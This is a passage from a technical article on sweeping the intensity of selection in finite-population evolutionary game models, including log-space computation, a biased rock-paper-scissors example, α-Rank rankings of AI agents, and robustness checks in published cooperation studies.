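            W(i) = LOGSUMEXP([ r(k → i) + r(l → i),
                               r(l → k) + r(k → i),
                               r(k → l) + r(l → i) ])
        share(i) = exp( W(i) − LOGSUMEXP(W) )
        store the shares and the order of the W(i)
    wherever the order differs between neighbouring β values:
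        halve the interval repeatedly to locate the crossing
```

LOGRHO is the fixation formula in logarithms, and W(i) is the logarithm of the weight of all-i in the chain.

The logarithms are needed at high β. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, d = 4, N = 20 and β = 100, where a single ratio of losses to gains is about 10⁸⁴. The fixation formula multiplies up to 19 of these ratios, and the product of four already exceeds 10³⁰⁸, roughly the largest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store. A program that multiplies them directly will return zero or an error, although the true fixation probability is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁷. LOGSUMEXP subtracts the largest logarithm before it takes any exponentials, so no exponential can exceed 1.

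Comparing the W(i) is also safer than comparing the shares. At high β, the shares of two rare strategies can both round to zero and look tied, even if one strategy is a billion times more common than the other.

The number of products in each weight grows quickly with the number of strategies, from 3 with three strategies to 16 with four and 262,144 with eight. Programs then solve the chain's balance equations instead of listing the products. Strong selection can cause rounding errors here too. Hindersin and colleagues tested their algorithms by repeating the calculations with more digits and found that the errors shrank rapidly.

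Computing time is rarely a problem for an exact sweep with few strategies. Hindersin and colleagues point out that a program that stores the running product evaluates only N − 1 ratios for each fixation probability, while a naive one evaluates N(N − 1)/2. The computing time does not depend on the game or on β, and the weak-selection formula is in general no faster to evaluate. For simulations, computing time does depend on β, because β affects both how long each run lasts and how many runs the modeller needs.

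Modellers can also use existing software. *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* (2013) comes with a Python package, stationary, which calculates exact long-run distributions for processes that move between any two states equally often in both directions, and approximate ones for other processes. Another Python package, EGTtools, handles the limit of rare mutation. *An evolutionary model of rhythmic accelerando in animal vocal signalling* uses it to study which rates of acceleration in animal calls can resist invasion by others. The Python code for the sweeps in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* is also public. Calculating in logarithms would remove the overflow limit on those sweeps.

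### A sweep of biased rock-paper-scissors

In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) use a biased game of rock-paper-scissors to show how a ranking can depend on the intensity of selection. The equilibrium they report fits a game in which Rock wins 1 from Scissors, Paper wins 0.5 from Rock and Scissors wins 0.1 from Paper. The table gives the pseudocode's results for this game with 50 players, averaged payoffs and the Fermi rule.

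| β | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| 0.01 | 35.7% | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| 0.1 | 28.4% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 71.6% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 28.2% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The pattern is the same as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes. Rock has the largest total margin, 0.5 compared with 0.4 for Paper, so it is slightly ahead in the first row. Paper overtakes it near β = 0.008, and the shares return to one third at very high β.

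This crossing hardly matters in practice, since Rock's lead never exceeds about 0.12 percentage points. A simulation would need a few hundred million mutants to detect it, while the exact calculation shows it immediately. Paper's rise to more than 70% matters far more, and it doesn't appear in either the weak or the strong limit.

Increasing the population to 500 players lowers the β at which Paper overtakes Rock from about 0.008 to about 0.0008, because at such low intensities only the product Nβ matters. The shares become equal again at the same β as before, because this depends on β times the smallest stake and not on N. At the original population size, replacing the Fermi rule with the error-function rule lowers the β at which Paper overtakes Rock to about 0.004, because the error-function rule responds 2.26 times as strongly to small payoff differences.

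Frequent mutation can also change the order of the strategies. If β is 1 and 1% of revisions are random choices among the three strategies, the equation for the expected change has a very large population settling at 67% Paper, 26% Scissors and 7% Rock. Scissors is second in this mixture, but the chain puts Rock second at this β for any large population. The chain fails here because the three strategies can coexist in a stable mixture even though no two of them can, so checking each pair for coexistence would not have revealed the problem.

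### Raising β until a ranking settles

α-Rank is a method for ranking AI agents, and it uses a sweep to find the strong-selection limit, not to test whether a conclusion holds at every intensity. Its strategies are whole agents, such as versions of a chess program, and their payoffs are their average results against each other. A game with several roles has one population for each role, and players imitate only members of their own population. The rest is familiar: rare mutation, the Fermi rule, and a score equal to the share of time spent at each strategy, or at each combination of strategies if there are several roles. The method's α, which Omidshafiei and colleagues call the ranking-intensity, plays the part of β.

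"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" recommends starting with a small selection intensity, α, and increasing it exponentially until the ranking of strategies converges. If α were infinite, populations would never move to a strategy with a lower payoff. The Markov chain that models these moves could then split into groups of strategies that a population can enter but not leave, and the share of time spent on each strategy in the long run would depend on where the chain started. A large but finite α keeps a small chance of moving between these groups, which gives a single ranking.

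The strong limit is practical because only the order of the payoffs matters there, so nobody has to choose a payoff scale. But an agent that wins 51% of its games against another then counts the same as one that wins them all. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game, α-Rank gives a three-way tie, which Omidshafiei and colleagues consider correct because a mutant can repeatedly displace each of the three strategies. The tie would mislead someone who wants to know how a population with β = 1 behaves, since that population plays Paper more than 70% of the time.

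Stopping as soon as the order looks settled is risky, as the same game shows. In the table, Paper leads Rock and Rock leads Scissors from β = 0.01 to β = 10. A program that stopped after three tenfold increases in β without a change in the order would put Paper first and miss the tie at higher β. The program should therefore keep increasing β until the shares also stop changing.

Computer arithmetic can also end the search too early. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022), which applies the method to games with uncertain payoffs, says that in practice one looks for the largest α at which the chain is still connected at the computer's finite precision. Suppose the payoffs are win rates in a population of 50, and one agent loses every game against the others. At an α of about 15, its chance of taking over from any of them becomes too small for the computer to store, and the chain is no longer connected.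 At that α, an agent that wins 51% of its games against another takes over from it only about a quarter of the time, whereas the limit assumes it always does. Calculating in logarithms allows a much higher α.

Comparing values of α with values of β also requires a conversion. In the single-population version of α-Rank, each of two competing strategies receives the payoff it earns against the other. When payoffs are win rates, the payoff difference is about twice that in a well-mixed population, so an α of 0.5 has the same effect as a β of about 1. The discrepancy is more serious in coordination games, because this version ignores what a strategy earns against itself. In the earlier example with a = 5, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 2, A and B would tie at every α, whereas A is ahead at every positive β in the well-mixed model.

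The choice of α matters little for some sets of agents. Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, taken at different stages of its training. The rankings hardly changed over the sweep. The final snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, and the next scored 0.22, although one taken 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones. Stable rankings are plausible because later snapshots are generally stronger, which makes the cycles that cause rank changes less common. A set of ten agents that play simulated football had many cycles, and six of the agents kept a positive share in the limit.

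*OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for research on learning in games, has a built-in sweep over α, the intensity of selection. It recommends sweeping when the range of possible payoffs is unknown, because a value of α high enough for one game may be too low for another.

### What published checks vary

Studies of cooperation and trust differ in how much they vary besides β. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (Lim, 2020) is among the more thorough. In its game, an investor with one unit of money sends part of it to a trustee, who receives triple that amount and returns some share. Investors and trustees form separate populations that imitate only among themselves. Each side has 11 strategies, so the rare-mutation chain has 121 states.

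When both populations had the same β, the most common outcome was that trustees returned nothing, at all four intensities from 0.005 to 1.5. If Lim had varied only this shared β, the result would have looked robust. But when Lim set β to 0.05 for investors and 0.005 for trustees, the most common outcome was that investors sent everything and trustees returned nearly all of it. Investors gain by sending more whenever trustees return more than a third of what they receive, and they respond to this. Trustees copy each other almost at random, so the share they return drifts over the whole range.

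Lim also varied the population sizes, the mutation rates and the number of strategies. Having far fewer trustees than investors raised average trust and return, much as a lower β for trustees did. Unequal mutation rates and different numbers of strategies hardly affected these averages, but the most common strategy changed with the number of strategies. The result about averages is therefore more reliable than the one about nearly complete trust. Even so, trustees returned a middling share on average, as they would if payoffs had no effect on them.

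Lim showed that some of these sweeps can be combined. When Nβ for the trustees was held at 0.25, changing their number from 10 to 1,000 hardly affected the results. At low β, a single sweep over Nβ can therefore replace separate sweeps over N and β. This fails at high β, where the outcome of a single comparison depends on β alone.

Lim then used simulations to test the assumption that mutations are rare. With 50 investors and 10 trustees, both populations were uniform 98% of the time at a mutation rate of 0.0001, 82% at 0.001 and 15% at 0.01. Even at 0.01, the chain correctly predicted how that 15% was divided among the uniform states. To cover the remaining time, Lim recorded which strategy was most frequent at each moment and found a similar pattern up to a mutation rate of 0.1. The chain's main prediction therefore holds at mutation rates well above those for which it is derived, at least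 for this game and these intensities.

*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) studies a repeated public goods game with cooperators, defectors and excluders. Excluders contribute and also give up some of their payoff to monitor the group and expel defectors. The main results for finite populations use 100 players, a selection intensity of β = 2 and a mutation rate of 1%. Most of the robustness check is in the supplement, which adds the limits of weak and strong selection, both with rare mutation.

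If excluders expel defectors late in the game, defectors are the most common strategy in both the weak and strong selection limits. With early exclusion, excluders are the most common under weak selection and all three strategies are equally common under strong selection, but cooperators are the most common in the main results. Neither limit contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that early exclusion favours cooperation, because excluders also contribute. It is unclear why the most common strategy differs, because both β and the mutation rate differ between the calculations. Using the chain at β = 2 would separate the two effects.

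Thorough sweeps are harder on networks. McAvoy and Wakeley tested their weak-selection formula on networks of 50 individuals. For each of the 1,225 pairs of individuals, the formula requires the probability that the two use the same strategy when payoffs have no effect. An exact calculation at higher β would have to track all of the roughly 10¹⁵ arrangements of the two strategies. Beyond weak selection, they had to rely on simulations, each of which covers only one intensity.

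| Study | Intensities | What else varies | Where the sweep appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* | From 0 to the overflow limit | Payoffs, population size, number of strategies, imitation rule | Main text |
| Omidshafiei and colleagues | From low values until the ranking settles | The game | Main text |
| Lim | 0.005 to 1.5, and different values for the two roles | Population size, mutation rate, number of strategies | Main text |
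| Liu and colleagues | 2, plus both limits | Mutation rate, round of exclusion | Limits in the supplement |
| Nowak | 0.1 to 10,000 | Population size, mutation rate | Mostly in the supplement |

Nowak would have missed most of the cooperation he found at high costs if he had swept β only in populations of 100.

### Common mistakes

Some authors test only the limits of weak and strong selection. This can prove that a ranking changes, because strategies ranked differently at low and high β must cross somewhere in between. However, as the games with three strategies showed, a ranking that is the same at both limits can still change in between. Testing the limits is still useful because a single derivation can cover a whole class of games, whereas a numerical sweep covers one game at a time.

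A sweep tests only some values of β, so if two strategies swap places twice between neighbouring values, their order looks unchanged. Plotting the difference between their W values makes this easier to notice, because the curve will dip towards zero near the missed crossings. A finer grid there will show whether the strategies swap places.

Authors may also vary β but keep the population size N and mutation rate fixed. This can be misleading because the ranking of strategies at a given β can depend on N. In the biased rock-paper-scissors game with β = 0.003, Rock ranks first when N = 50, but Paper ranks first when N = 500. A statement that a ranking holds "for β below 0.008" is therefore incomplete without N. Reporting Nβ for changes in ranking at low intensities, and β times a named payoff difference for those at high intensities, would be more useful.

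Differences in payoff scale also make β values misleading to compare. Selection is much stronger at β = 2 in the exclusion game than at β = 10 in many of Nowak's simulations. Players in the exclusion game add up their payoffs over an average of ten rounds. If nobody excludes defectors, contributing in every round lowers a player's total payoff by 4, and at β = 2 someone who is 4 behind copies the other player 99.97% of the time. In Nowak's game with a cost of 0.95, a defector at β = 10 copies a player from a cooperating pair only 62% of the time.

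Another mistake is to report only a strategy's share when the claim is about its rank. In the table for rock-paper-scissors, Scissors is last with a share of about 28% at β = 0.01, but Rock is second with about the same share at β = 0.1. A plot of only the cooperators' share has the same problem when there are several other strategies, because it doesn't show whether cooperators are the most common. The opposite mistake is to report a change in rank without giving the difference between the shares. Rock and Scissors are only 0.2 percentage points apart at β = 10, so few conclusions should depend on which is ahead.

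Simulations at high β are often too short. Researchers can estimate the required length in advance from the fixation probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors with 50 players and β = 1, a full cycle through the three strategies takes an average of about 29 mutants. A run with 2,900 mutants therefore covers about 100 cycles and estimates Paper's share with a standard error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to show that Paper is the most common strategy. In a coordination game at the same β, a single switch may take millions of mutants, so researchers need to compare runs from different starting points. The runs are too short if their results disagree, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are long enough, since all of them may have missed the same rare event.

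The result of a sweep also depends on which strategies the model includes. If a model of rock-paper-scissors included only Rock and Paper, Paper would lead at every positive β, and a sweep would never show Rock ahead. Adding Scissors makes that reversal possible. Modellers can guard against this problem by adding strategies that real mutants could plausibly use and repeating the sweep. If a rank change appears, removing one strategy at a time shows which one is responsible. The random games showed that a rank change somewhere in the list becomes very likely as the number of strategies grows, so it is best to decide beforehand which comparison the conclusion depends on.
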